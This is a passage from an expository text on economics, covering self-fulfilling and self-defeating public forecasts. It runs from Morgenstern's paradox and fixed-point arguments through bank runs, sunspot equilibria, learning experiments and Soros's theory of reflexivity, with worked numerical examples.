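Morgenstern worked on his book *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting") at Harvard, where the Harvard Economic Service was looking for regular patterns in charts called the ABC curves. Robert Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, describes several of the book's objections to forecasting. Morgenstern argued that economic data were too few and too varied for statistical methods, and that the processes behind prices followed only loose laws. He also argued that consumers would react to the forecast itself, which is the only one of these objections that depends on the forecast being published.

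According to Walter Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), Morgenstern wrote that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". He compared forecasters and the public to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. Holmes is escaping by train to Dover, with Moriarty in pursuit. If Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover, he should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can foresee this and get off there too. Holmes should then go to Dover, which Moriarty can also foresee, and so on without end. Morgenstern called this an insoluble paradox, and thought it became much worse with more than two people.

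The comparison with Holmes suits some forecasts better than others. He has a reason to defy any public prediction of where he will get off the train, but lettuce growers don't want to prove the agriculture ministry wrong, so its price forecast of 8 dollars can come true.

### The replies of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the market for an ordinary commodity, and Simon studied elections in which voters see the polls. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out the argument they shared. The reaction function *R* gives the outcome *R*(*P*) that follows when a forecast *P* is published. The forecast is correct when *P* is a fixed point, so that *R*(*P*) = *P*. At least one correct forecast exists if the outcome must stay within fixed limits and *R* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in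 the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

Suppose a private poll shows that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote if nobody publishes a forecast. Some voters like to back a winner, so each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50 adds 0.3 points to the candidate's share. A forecast of *p* percent then produces an actual share of

40 + 0.3*p* percent.

In this example, the candidate's vote share is 40 + 0.3*p* percent when the published forecast is *p* percent. If the forecaster publishes the private figure of 55 percent, the candidate wins 56.5 percent and the forecast is wrong. If the forecaster publishes 80 percent, the candidate wins only 64 percent. The forecast is correct only if *p* = 40 + 0.3*p*, which gives *p* = 40/0.7, or about 57.1 percent.

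A graph shows why such a number must exist even when the formula is more complicated. The forecast runs along the bottom and the actual result up the side, both from 0 to 100 percent. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right contains every point where the two agree. The reaction function is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal, because no result can be below 0, and ends on or below it, because no result can exceed 100. If the curve has no breaks, it must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

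Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several numbers at once, such as the shares of five parties. A common illustration uses two identical sheets of paper, one lying flat on the other. If someone crumples the top sheet without tearing it and puts it back within the edges of the bottom one, at least one of its points will lie directly above where it started.

There may be more than one forecast that would come true if published. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers this a greater difficulty than having no such forecast.

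The argument also holds when voters react against the forecast. Suppose another candidate would win 52 percent without a forecast, but voters sympathise with whoever is behind. For forecasts near 50 percent, each point above 50 lowers the candidate's share by 1.5 points. If the forecaster publishes 52 percent, the candidate gets 49 percent and loses. Morgenstern was therefore right that publication can make an otherwise correct forecast wrong. But if the forecaster publishes 50.8 percent, the candidate's share falls by 1.2 points to 50.8 percent, as forecast.

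Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that public and private prediction share the same main difficulties. Grunberg was slightly more cautious in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), saying that in most self-defeating cases at least one correct prediction exists "conceptually".

### A bar for which every forecast is wrong

The argument fails if the curve has a gap where it would have crossed the diagonal. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) gives an example based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. A hundred people decide separately each week whether to go, and they enjoy the evening only if fewer than 60 turn up. If they all believe a published forecast, all 100 go when it is below 60, and nobody goes when it is 60 or more. Attendance is therefore always 0 or 100, but a forecast of 0 brings all 100 people and a forecast of 100 brings nobody, so no forecast can come true.

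In Arthur's own model of the bar, nobody published a forecast. He simulated 100 people, each with a personal set of rules for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person followed whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60. About 60 percent of the rules in use predicted fewer than 60 people, and about 40 percent predicted more. Individuals kept switching rules, but the overall split stayed much the same. This depended on people disagreeing, because if everyone had followed the same rule, the bar would have been full or empty every week.

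The jump occurs because everyone changes their mind at the same forecast. Suppose instead that people tolerate different crowd sizes, so that one person goes only if the forecast is below 1, another only if it is below 2, and so on up to 100. A forecast of 50 then attracts exactly the 50 people whose limits are above 50. A large and varied population can therefore remove Morgenstern's paradox, although he thought that more people would make it worse.

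This also answers the objection that the theorem can't apply to elections because votes come in whole numbers and a candidate's share can't change continuously. If a million voters all switch at different forecasts, each switch moves the result by only 0.0001 percentage points, so some forecast will be right to within about that much.

### Forecasts that are right on average

When no single number works, a forecaster can choose between two at random. In the bar example, suppose the forecaster announces 59 with a probability of 59.4 percent and 60 otherwise. All 100 people come when the forecast is 59, and nobody comes when it is 60, so average attendance is 59.4, the same as the average forecast. John von Neumann and Morgenstern later dealt with Holmes and Moriarty similarly, by having each man choose his station at random with suitable odds.

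Perdomo shows that randomising works for any reaction function, however many jumps it has, if outcomes stay within fixed limits. Perdomo also shows that forecasters can find suitable forecasts efficiently from data. These forecasts can pass stricter tests than being right on average, as long as the tests treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. Across all the bar's forecasts of "about 60", average attendance would be about 60.

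But every forecast for the bar is badly wrong, by 41 people on some nights and 60 on others. Anyone who looks only at the nights when the forecast is 59 will notice that the bar is always full. Once the patrons notice this, they will presumably stop going when the forecast is 59, which changes the reaction function.

Forecasts that are right on average can also be nearly useless. Perdomo describes an event whose chance of happening is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50 percent and a very slightly higher number will be right on average, but the forecasts are no more informative than a coin toss. A forecast of 0 would be off by one point, since the event would then happen 1 percent of the time, but people would know almost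 exactly what to expect.

### What the forecaster has to know

Public prediction is harder than Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion suggests. A private forecaster needs to know what will happen if nobody hears the forecast, while a public forecaster also needs to know the reaction function, which includes how many people will believe the forecast. If only half the voters in the first election believe it, each point above 50 adds 0.15 points instead of 0.3, and the correct forecast falls from 57.1 percent to 55.9. Palacio-Vera points out that the correct forecast is different for every degree of belief, so a correct forecast may exist even if no forecaster ever finds it.

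Forecasters who are unsure how people will react to a forecast may do best to publish a number they expect to be wrong on average. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows this for forecasts that a policymaker will use. In the election, suppose each point of the forecast above 50 is equally likely to add nothing or 0.6 points to the result. The average effect is still 0.3 points, so a forecast of 57.1 percent is right on average, but the result will be either 55 or 59.3. A forecast of 56 leads to either 55 or 58.6, which averages 56.8. This forecast is too low on average, but its average squared error is about 15 percent smaller. A forecast closer to 50 gives voters less to react to, which makes the result easier to predict.

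Publishing forecasts repeatedly may help find the correct one. Suppose the forecaster could rerun the first election, each time publishing the previous result as the new forecast. The forecasts would go from 55 to 56.5 to 56.95 and soon settle near 57.1. In the election with sympathy for the underdog, the same method would give 52, 49, 53.5 and then 46.75, moving further from the correct 50.8 each time. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists in both cases, but does not provide a way to find it.

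Palacio-Vera reaches a more hopeful result with a model in which people learn from their errors. Its "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. If there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people will believe the public one. The result applies to situations that people face repeatedly, so it is less helpful for a single election.

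The 1954 argument also depends on people reacting to the number itself, without considering how the forecaster chose it. If voters know that the forecaster has raised the figure to allow for their reaction, they could work back from 57.1 percent to the private poll figure of 55 and react to that instead, which would give the candidate 56.5 percent. A forecaster who foresaw this could publish 56.5, but would need to know how far the voters had followed the reasoning, the same problem Holmes and Moriarty faced in predicting each other.

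A forecast may also have to be correct given a large body of data, rather than for one known situation. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied such forecasts in a general model of trade under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct forecast could fail to exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless forecasts used only a very narrow class of data.

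### How voters react to polls

*How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* describes a survey experiment in which people who learned that a party was gaining in the polls became more likely to vote for it. There was weaker evidence that falling parties lost votes, and no evidence that they gained any from sympathy. The effects were in the same direction for large and small parties. In a survey experiment with a national sample of Americans, Besco (2016) found that party supporters were less likely to back a candidate who was far behind, especially if they often discussed their vote with other people.

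Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, note that published studies disagree about how strongly voters shift toward leading parties or toward trailing ones. They attribute support for leading parties to a mental shortcut and support for trailing ones to a concern for fairness. If they are right, the direction of the reaction could vary between elections, depending on whether voters think the trailing party has been treated unfairly.

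These experiments suggest that reactions like the one in the first election are more common than strong sympathy for the underdog. But a survey taken just after people have seen a poll can't show how much the same poll would move votes in a real campaign, where people see many other polls. A forecaster who wanted to publish 57.1 percent would need to know the size of that effect.

The experiments also don't show whether a small change in a forecast ever causes an abrupt change in how people react, which seems most likely where election rules contain a threshold. Suppose a small party needs 5 percent of the vote to enter parliament, and supporters of a larger ally vote for it whenever it seems likely to fall short. If any forecast below 5 percent leads to a result of 7 percent, and any forecast of 5 percent or more leads to a result of 4 percent, no published forecast can come true. The change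 would be less abrupt if the ally's supporters disagreed about how large a margin was safe.

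## Models with several self-consistent outcomes, and which one people learn

In the example of the small party near the 5 percent threshold, no published forecast could come true, but in Merton's bank example, a forecast of survival and a forecast of failure could each come true. Assuming that people forecast correctly does not determine which outcome they will expect, so an economist who wants a unique prediction has to explain separately why people expect one outcome rather than the other.

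### A sound bank that can fail

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) introduced what became the standard model of bank runs. Diamond works through a numerical example of it in *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007).

A hundred people each have 1 dollar to invest. The investment is worth 2 dollars if they hold it for two periods, but only 1 dollar if they sell it after one. Twenty-five of them will need their money early, and nobody knows in advance who. A bank can insure them by offering 1.28 dollars to anyone who withdraws early and about 1.81 to anyone who waits. If only 25 people withdraw early, the bank sells 32 dollars of the investment to pay them. The other 68 dollars grow to 136, enough to pay the 75 who waited about 1.81 each. The average payment is lower than if people had invested on their own (1.68 dollars instead of 1.75), but cautious people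 will accept that in return for the insurance.

The bank can't tell who really needs the money, so it has to pay 1.28 dollars to anyone who asks. Suppose a fraction *f* of depositors withdraw early. For each dollar deposited, the bank sells 1.28*f* of its investments. What remains doubles in value, and each person who waited gets

2(1 − 1.28*f*) / (1 − *f*).

Waiting is better than withdrawing if this is more than 1.28. Multiplying both sides by 1 − *f* gives 2 − 2.56*f* > 1.28 − 1.28*f*, so *f* must be less than 0.72/1.28, or 0.5625.

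| Early withdrawals | Investments the bank sells | Payment to each person who waits | Better choice for someone who can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $32.00 | $1.81 | Wait |
| 40 | $51.20 | $1.63 | Wait |
| 56 | $71.68 | $1.29 | Wait |
| 57 | $72.96 | $1.26 | Withdraw |
| 70 | $89.60 | $0.69 | Withdraw |
| 79 or more | All | Nothing | Withdraw |

If everyone expects 56 withdrawals or fewer, only the 25 who need money will withdraw, but if everyone expects 57 or more, all 100 will. The only forecasts that come true are therefore 25 and 100. In a run, a bank that pays people in the order they arrive can give 78 of them the full $1.28, which leaves 16 cents for the other 22.

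Small changes in expectations do not move the bank from one outcome to the other, so a run won't start because depositors forecast 27 withdrawals or stop because they forecast 97. Diamond concludes that a run needs a trigger that nearly all depositors see and believe the others have seen. A false newspaper story could be enough, even if many readers know it is false, because they may expect other people to act on it. Diamond also suggests that a bank should have a large lobby, so that passers-by don't see a queue in the street and conclude that a run has begun.

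### Removing the bad outcome

A bank that paid only 1 dollar for early withdrawals could not suffer a run, but it would provide no insurance. A better remedy is to announce that the bank will stop paying after 25 early withdrawals. Anyone who waits is then sure of 1.81 dollars however many others try to withdraw, so nobody has a reason to run and the bank never has to turn anyone away. This works only if depositors believe the announcement and the bank knows how many people will really need money. If that number varies, the bank will sometimes refuse people who need money.

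Deposit insurance avoids that difficulty. The government guarantees the bank's payments however many people withdraw, and it can keep that promise because it can raise taxes. If depositors believe the promise, they don't run, and the government pays nothing. Diamond adds that insurance can create incentive problems if governments regulate banks badly.

A Cato Institute article objects that the theory is based more on myths about American banking than on its history. It cites Barrie Wigmore's argument that the 1933 run was on the dollar. People withdrew money from banks they thought sound because they expected Franklin Roosevelt to devalue the dollar and wanted gold first. If so, they feared devaluation rather than what other depositors would do, and guaranteeing their deposits in dollars would not have removed that fear.

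Differences in what people know may also leave only one outcome. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin studied cases where each person receives a slightly different private report on how strong a bank or a currency is. Someone with a very bad report will withdraw whatever others do. Someone with a slightly better report knows that others may have seen very bad ones, and so withdraws too. The same reasoning applies to successively better reports up to a single cutoff, above which people stay. Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested the idea in 2004 with groups of 15 people who could attack a currency. People used cutoffs, but they also did so when everyone saw the same information, where the theory allows several outcomes. Their decisions varied less in that case than with private reports.

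### Signals that matter because people believe in them

Diamond remarks that even sunspots could cause runs if everyone believed they did. Economists use "sunspot" for any event that has no effect on resources or preferences and changes outcomes only because people expect it to. The term alludes to the theory of William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist, that the solar cycle caused business cycles by affecting harvests. Costas Azariadis helped develop the modern theory of sunspots in 1981, as did David Cass and Karl Shell in 1983. Cass and Shell's *Do Sunspots Matter?* asks whether self-fulfilling prophecies can have real effects when people have rational expectations.

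Suppose many towns have a bank like Diamond's, and each mayor tosses a coin in public on the day early withdrawals begin. The depositors believe that tails means a run. When the coin lands tails, each expects all the others to withdraw, so they all do. When it lands heads, only the 25 who need money withdraw. An economist who compared the towns would find that the coin predicted runs perfectly, but only because depositors believed it would, since the coin has no effect on the banks' investments. A public forecast by an AI system could play the same role as the coin.

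The model is equally consistent with four patterns: runs after heads only, after tails only, after both results or after neither. If the mayor drew one of ten cards instead of tossing a coin, there would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns. Economists call this indeterminacy. People who expected frequent runs would not deposit their money, which limits how often the signal can cause a run, but the model still doesn't determine which signal people will follow.

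In Cass and Shell's model, sunspots have no effect if everyone can insure against them beforehand. They can have an effect if some people cannot take part in the insurance market, for example because they have not yet been born. A sceptic might reply that if sunspots caused large swings, someone could make money by selling insurance against them, which would remove the swings.

### Copying the last price or averaging all of them

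Economists also try to narrow down the outcomes by asking which of them people would reach if they began with wrong forecasts and learned from experience. This matters even when a model has only one self-consistent outcome, because people might never find it. Consider a market like Muth's in which

*p* = 10 + *α* × expected *p*,

with *α* = −1.5. The only forecast that comes true is 10/2.5, or 4 dollars. Suppose everyone starts by expecting 5 dollars. In one version of the market, they then expect whatever the last price was. In the other, they expect the average of all past prices.

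| Round | Forecast when copying | Price | Forecast when averaging | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 0.63 | 4.38 | 3.44 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 9.06 | 4.06 | 3.91 |
| 5 | 9.06 | 0 | 4.02 | 3.96 |
| 6 | 0 | 10.00 | 4.01 | 3.98 |

Copying makes each error 1.5 times as large as the one before and in the opposite direction. In round 5 the formula gives a negative price, and if prices can't fall below zero, the market then alternates between 0 and 10 dollars forever. Averaging works because each new price counts for less as more prices accumulate. The *t*-th price multiplies the gap between the forecast and 4 dollars by 1 − (1 − *α*)/*t*, which is 1 − 2.5/*t* here. From the third price onwards, this factor lies between 0 and 1, so the gap keeps shrinking.

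In a market with *α* above 1, the factor would always exceed 1. A forecast slightly too high would lead to an even higher price, and averaging would move people further and further from the fixed point.

The general condition is called E-stability, short for expectational stability. If people believe that the price is *a* on average, the actual average price is 10 + *αa*. People who learn gradually move their belief towards what they observe, at a speed of

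d*a*/d*τ* = (10 + *αa*) − *a*,

where *τ* is a notional time in which learning takes place. An outcome is E-stable if beliefs that start close to it return to it under this equation. In this market, that happens when *α* is below 1.

According to Evans and McGough's *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics* (2020), Margaret Bray and Eugene Savin studied people in such a market who estimate prices by least squares, the usual way to fit a line to data. In 1986 they proved that these people reach the rational-expectations outcome with probability 1 if *α* is below 1. In 1989 Albert Marcet and Thomas Sargent, working with a wider class of reflexive models, proved that the probability is zero if *α* is above 1. QuantEcon's *Least Squares Learning in Self-Referential Models* calls this class self-referential. Evans and Honkapohja established the link between E-stability and least-squares learning in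 further models, where the proofs are harder.

People who think the economy may have changed have a reason to give recent prices more weight. If they always move their forecast a fraction *γ* of the way towards the latest price (a *γ* of 1 means copying it), their forecasts settle down only if *γ* is less than 2/(1 − *α*), which is 0.8 in the example. Whether people learn the outcome therefore depends on how they learn as well as on the market.

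Even when people eventually learn a self-consistent outcome, they can approach it indirectly. Evans and McGough simulated a market in which the government unexpectedly imposed a 50 percent sales tax. Producers supplied less and the price jumped. At first they mistook the jump for a sign that costs had begun to affect the price more strongly. They therefore cut supply further, and the price rose above its new level before settling there. With rational expectations, the price would have gone straight to that level.

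### Interest-rate rules that people can learn

In 2002 James Bullard and Kaushik Mitra asked two questions about rules for setting interest rates. Does the rule leave only one stable rational-expectations outcome? And would people who learn from data reach that outcome? They used a model in which spending and inflation depend on what people expect for the next period. Suppose the central bank adds *φ* points to the interest rate for each point of inflation and *ψ* points for each percent that output is above normal. If it responds to current conditions, the answer to both questions is yes when

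*κ*(*φ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)*ψ* > 0.

Here *κ* measures how strongly output affects inflation, and *β* is the weight people give to the next period relative to this one. A central bank always meets the condition if it raises its rate by more than one point for each point of inflation and also responds positively to output. With the invented values *κ* = 0.02 and *β* = 0.99, a bank that raises its rate by only 0.81 points for each point of inflation, as Taylor estimated the Fed did before 1979, meets the condition only if it also adds more than 0.38 points for each percent of output.

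Other rules that look similar can be worse. If the bank responds to forecasts of inflation and output, a strong response to output gives the model several outcomes. Later studies found that some of these outcomes depend on sunspots and that people can learn them. If the bank responds to last period's figures, some rules that react weakly to inflation leave only one stable outcome, but people who learn from data will not reach it. A central bank therefore has to check that people can learn to expect its target, even if it has proved that the target is the only stable rational-expectations outcome.

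### Learning to follow a sunspot

Michael Woodford proved in 1990 that people in Azariadis's model economy could learn to follow a sunspot, even if at first they thought it made little difference. This can happen when the outcome in which people ignore the sunspot is unstable under learning. If prices happen to be slightly higher on days with sunspots, people begin to expect that, and their expectations increase the difference.

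Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2018), in *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, use a simpler model, in which each firm is more productive when other firms employ more workers. If the firms expect the others to employ *N* workers on average, each will choose to employ

- 6.25 workers if *N* is at most 11.5,
- (*N* − 9)² workers if *N* is between 11.5 and 13,
- 16 workers if *N* is at least 13.

The forecasts that come true are 6.25, 12.54 and 16. Learning leads firms away from 12.54, because a forecast of 12 leads them to employ 9 workers, while a forecast of 12.6 leads them to employ almost 13. Firms that start with forecasts below 12.54 will move towards 6.25, and firms that start above it will move towards 16.

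Suppose a random announcement each period predicts either "high" or "low" employment, and firms keep a separate average for each. If they initially expect more than 12.54 workers after "high" and fewer after "low", they learn to employ 16 workers after "high" and 6.25 after "low". If both initial forecasts are below 12.54, they learn to employ 6.25 whatever the announcement. E-stability reduces the number of possible outcomes, but the result still depends on initial beliefs.

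### Runs and sunspots in the laboratory

Rodney Garratt and Todd Keister tested bank runs in 2009 with groups of five people. Each person had $1 on deposit and could withdraw it or wait for $1.50. In one version of the game, the bank could pay two early withdrawals and still give everyone else $1.50, but a third withdrawal would leave nothing for those who waited. No group had all five people withdraw, and most had no withdrawals. Runs became more common when the experimenters sometimes forced a randomly chosen person to withdraw, especially if people had several chances to react to earlier withdrawals.

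In 2013 Jasmina Arifovic, Janet Hua Jiang and Yiping Xu found that groups of ten reliably ran on the bank when at least 70 percent of the group needed to wait for waiting to pay off. In Diamond's example, waiting pays off if 44 of the 75 people who can wait do so, or 59 percent. That is below 70 percent, although his bank differs from theirs in other ways. These experiments suggest that payoffs affect which outcome people choose, even where the theory treats both as possible.

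People can also learn to follow meaningless signals. Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, created a market with five buyers and five sellers in which either a high or a low price could be self-consistent. Before each trading period, they tossed a coin to decide whether to announce "the forecast is high" or "the forecast is low". In call markets, where everyone submits offers at the same time without seeing anyone else's, the price followed the announcements in every session. In double auctions, where traders can watch offers as they arrive, it did so in fewer than half of the sessions. When the announcements were "sunshine" or "rain" instead, even traders in call markets did not follow them.

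Arifovic and colleagues tested their employment model on groups of six people over 50 rounds. When people were paid according to their firms' profits, four of six groups followed the random announcements closely. Of the other two, one seemed to settle near the high outcome and the other near the low one. When people were paid for accurate forecasts instead, five of six groups followed the announcements. The profit-paid groups that followed the announcements earned less than they would have by staying at the high outcome, because a firm earns 8 units when employment is high and only 3.125 when it is low.

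However, each group first played six practice rounds in which the experimenters made employment match the announcements, so the result mainly shows that people keep following a signal that has worked before. Dietmar Fehr, Frank Heinemann and Aniol Llorente-Saguer ran an experiment without such training. Paired participants each chose a number between 0 and 100 and earned more the closer their numbers were. Without a signal they soon settled on 50, but with a random public signal of 0 or 100 they learned to choose the number it showed.

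### When experience leads to the right price

In learning-to-forecast experiments, people predict a price that depends on their own predictions, and they earn money for accuracy. Bao and Duffy (2016), in *Adaptive versus eductive learning*, set the price with the equation *p* = 60 + *α* × average forecast, plus a small random shock, and showed the equation to all participants. In some of their markets, three people made forecasts for 50 rounds. Bao and Duffy counted a market as converged once its average forecast came within 3 of the correct price and stayed there.

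| *α* | Correct price | Does copying the last price converge? | Does averaging past prices converge? | Three-person markets that converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 40 | Yes | Yes | 10 of 10 |
| −0.9 | 31.58 | Yes | Yes | 10 of 10 |
| −2 | 20 | No | Yes | 11 of 11 |
| −4 | 12 | No | Yes | 4 of 10 |

E-stability holds in every row, yet most markets failed to converge when *α* was −4. All 14 people who forecast alone in a market with this *α* found the correct price, after about 5 rounds on average, so the arithmetic was not the obstacle. In a group, each person also has to guess what the others will do.

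People who know the equation can sometimes find the answer by reasoning alone, which economists call eductive learning. With *α* = −0.5, the price can't exceed 60, so nobody sensible forecasts more than that. The price therefore can't fall below 30, which means it can't exceed 45, and so on until only 40 remains. With *α* = −4, the second step gives a lower bound of −180, which rules out nothing. For groups of three, the exact condition for this reasoning to work is *α* ≥ −3, which fits the results in the table. Bao and Duffy classified most people as learning either from past prices or by reasoning, in roughly equal numbers.

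The outcome also depends on whether high forecasts lower or raise the price. In 2009 Peter Heemeijer, Cars Hommes and colleagues compared markets of six people in which the correct price was always 60. In markets with negative feedback, which the lettuce market also has, each extra unit in the average forecast lowered the price by about 0.95. These markets soon settled near 60. In markets with positive feedback, each extra unit raised the price by about 0.95, as when investors buy a share because they expect it to rise. People in these markets quickly came to agree, but often on prices far from 60, and prices tended to rise and fall in slow waves.

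Both kinds of market are E-stable, since *α* is below 1. But with positive feedback, a forecast of 70 produces a price of 69.5, so people see only a small error and have little reason to change their forecasts. If everyone forecast the average of past prices, the forecast would still be about 68 after 50 rounds. A proof that people eventually learn the correct price can therefore be useless for predicting prices over any period that matters in practice.

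R. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Marco Pangallo and Hommes repeated such experiments in 2025 with language models in place of people. The models reproduced the broad contrast between positive and negative feedback when they could see the previous three rounds and their answers were varied enough. But they behaved more alike than people do. This similarity could matter in a real market, since the crowd in Arthur's bar stayed near 60 only because its patrons disagreed.

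### What a proof has to cover

We can prove that everyone who waits at Diamond's bank will receive at least 1.80 dollars if we assume that only 25 people withdraw early. But rational expectations don't justify that assumption, because a run is also consistent with them. If we have to cover both outcomes, we can't prove that people who wait will receive anything.

If the bank stops paying after 25 withdrawals, the original claim can again be proved, without any assumption about what depositors expect. The proof still assumes that the bank keeps to this limit and that exactly 25 people need their money. Where nobody can change the system in this way, the proof has to include a reason for ruling out the other outcomes. E-stability can be part of that reason, but it assumes that people learn in a particular way and may leave more than one outcome, as in the employment model.

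Even a proof that covers every self-consistent outcome may not be enough. Most of Bao and Duffy's groups with *α* = −4 did not settle near the only self-consistent price, so a proof about those 50 rounds would have to allow for wrong forecasts. It could still use the fact that, apart from the effect of the shocks, the price stays between 0 and 60 whatever anyone forecasts.

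## Soros's reflexivity and financial theories that change markets

In Bao and Duffy's experiments, bad forecasts moved the actual price but not the correct price, which an equation fixed. The financier George Soros argues that in financial markets bad forecasts can move both, because a company's share price affects the company. He set out this theory in a 2013 paper in the *Journal of Economic Methodology*.

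### Two functions that interfere

In this theory, thinking has a cognitive function, through which people try to understand the world, and a manipulative function, through which they try to change it to their advantage. When both operate at once, investors' views and the market depend on each other, so Soros concludes that neither gives a fixed starting point for working out the other. He calls the combination of reflexivity and fallibility the "human uncertainty principle". It leads to what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, in which nobody knows the probabilities of future events, or even what all the possible events are.

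A circular process has an uncertain outcome when events influence people's views without fully determining them. Circularity alone isn't enough, since the lettuce market is circular but 8 dollars is the only forecast that comes true. Soros largely agrees, since he calls fallibility the key source of Knightian uncertainty in human affairs. He adds that some human errors, such as those that cause road accidents, are regular enough to analyze with ordinary statistics.

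### How a high share price can raise earnings

One of Soros's examples is a company that increases its earnings per share by issuing new shares at an inflated price. Many American conglomerates, which bought up unrelated businesses, grew this way in the 1960s.

Suppose a conglomerate has 1 million shares and earns 1 million dollars a year. Investors expect it to grow, so they pay 20 dollars a share, or 20 times earnings. It buys a dull company that also earns 1 million dollars but costs only 10 times earnings, paying with 500,000 new shares. The conglomerate now earns 2 million dollars on 1.5 million shares, or 1.33 dollars a share. Neither business has improved, but earnings per share have risen by a third. If investors take this as proof of growth and still pay 20 times earnings, the share price rises to 26.67 dollars.

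The conglomerate can then do the same with a company twice as large, which raises earnings to 1.78 dollars a share and the price to 35.56. But each purchase has to be about twice as large as the last. When suitable companies run out and growth stops, investors may pay only 10 times earnings. The price then falls to 17.78 dollars, less than at the start, even though earnings per share are 78 percent higher.

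Soros thinks every bubble combines a real trend with a misconception about it. Here the trend is rising earnings per share, and the misconception is that good management produces the rise. At first few investors notice the trend. Once they do, their buying strengthens it. A setback may end the boom early, but if it survives, investors become more confident and their expectations move further from reality. In a "twilight period", many keep buying although they no longer believe in the boom. Finally the price turns down and the process runs in reverse, usually much faster.

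Lenders can make the same kind of mistake. In a property boom, they treat a building's value as independent of how easily people can borrow, even though easy credit helped raise it. In the 1970s, banks judged governments such as Brazil's by comparing their debts with national income and exports. The loans improved these ratios, which encouraged more lending until higher American interest rates ended the boom in 1982. Soros describes a similar loop in the euro area. The authorities treated all member governments' bonds as riskless, so banks bought the debt of weaker governments, and those governments' borrowing costs fell. The resulting property and consumption booms left their countries less able to repay.

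### When the loop dies out and when it grows

Two equations are enough to show how such a loop behaves. Let *v*(t) be what a company's business is worth per share in year t, and *p*(t) the share price. Investors pay what the business is worth, plus *c* dollars for each dollar by which its worth rose over the past year, because they expect growth to continue:

*p*(t) = *v*(t) + *c*[*v*(t) − *v*(t−1)].

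A high price helps the company to borrow and to buy other businesses. For each dollar by which the price exceeds its normal level of 100, the business will be worth *b* dollars above normal the next year:

*v*(t+1) = 100 + *b*[*p*(t) − 100].

If price and value are both 100 dollars, they stay there. Suppose good news raises the value to 110 dollars in year 1, and *b* is 0.8.

| Year | Value if *c* = 0 | Value if *c* = 1 | Value if *c* = 1.5 | Price if *c* = 1.5 |
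|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 125 |
| 2 | 108 | 116 | 120 | 135 |
| 3 | 106 | 118 | 128 | 140 |
| 4 | 105 | 115 | 132 | 138 |
| 5 | 104 | 110 | 130 | 128 |
| 6 | 103 | 105 | 122 | 110 |
| 8 | 102 | 94 | 90 | 62 |
| 10 | 101 | 92 | 51 | 24 |

When *c* is 0, investors ignore past growth and the effect of the news fades by a fifth each year. When *c* is 1, there is a boom and then a slump, but each wave is smaller than the last. When *c* is 1.5, the waves grow. In year 4, growth slows without any bad news. This reduces the part of the price that depended on growth, and the lower price then damages the business.

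In general, the disturbance dies out if *b* and *b* × *c* are both below 1, and grows if either is above 1. A strong misconception therefore does little lasting harm when prices barely affect companies. If *b* were 0, the price would be back at 100 by year 3 whatever *c* was. Soros complains that behavioural economists, who study how investors misprice shares, usually leave out how mispricing affects the companies.

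The busts in this model are as gradual as the booms. Soros says exchange rates behave like this, moving in large waves over several years. But in shares and property, busts tend to be more abrupt, partly because borrowers are forced to sell.

### Borrowing against land

In 1997 the economists Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and John Moore published a model of forced selling. Farmers in the model need land to grow crops and also use it as security for loans. Suppose a farmer owns land worth 100,000 dollars and owes 80,000, the most that lenders allow on land of that value. If land prices fall by 5 percent, the farmer's stake shrinks from 20,000 dollars to 15,000, which supports only 75,000 dollars' worth of land, so the farmer has to sell about a fifth of it. When many farmers sell, prices fall further. A 5 percent rise would let farmers buy more land but would not force them to.

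The land passes to people who use it less productively, so output falls too. One bad year can therefore depress output and land prices for several more years. Buyers foresee the slow recovery and immediately pay less for land, which makes the initial fall in its price larger.

Soros writes that there would be no reflexivity without fallibility, but in Kiyotaki and Moore's model, expectations and land prices affect each other even though everyone forecasts correctly after the initial surprise. People in the model fully understand this feedback loop, which the lenders in Soros's property boom overlook, but they are still subject to it. However, the model doesn't explain how a misconception could start a boom, because its main example begins with an outside shock, after which the economy returns to normal.

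### The debate in 2013

The journal published Soros's paper with contributions and critiques from 18 scholars, according to INET Oxford, a research institute at the University of Oxford. Soros did not claim to have discovered reflexivity. He credited Knight, Merton and Popper, as well as John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to guessing which contestant other people would find prettiest. He accepted only "up to a point" the charge that he was stating the obvious, because economists had ignored reflexivity.

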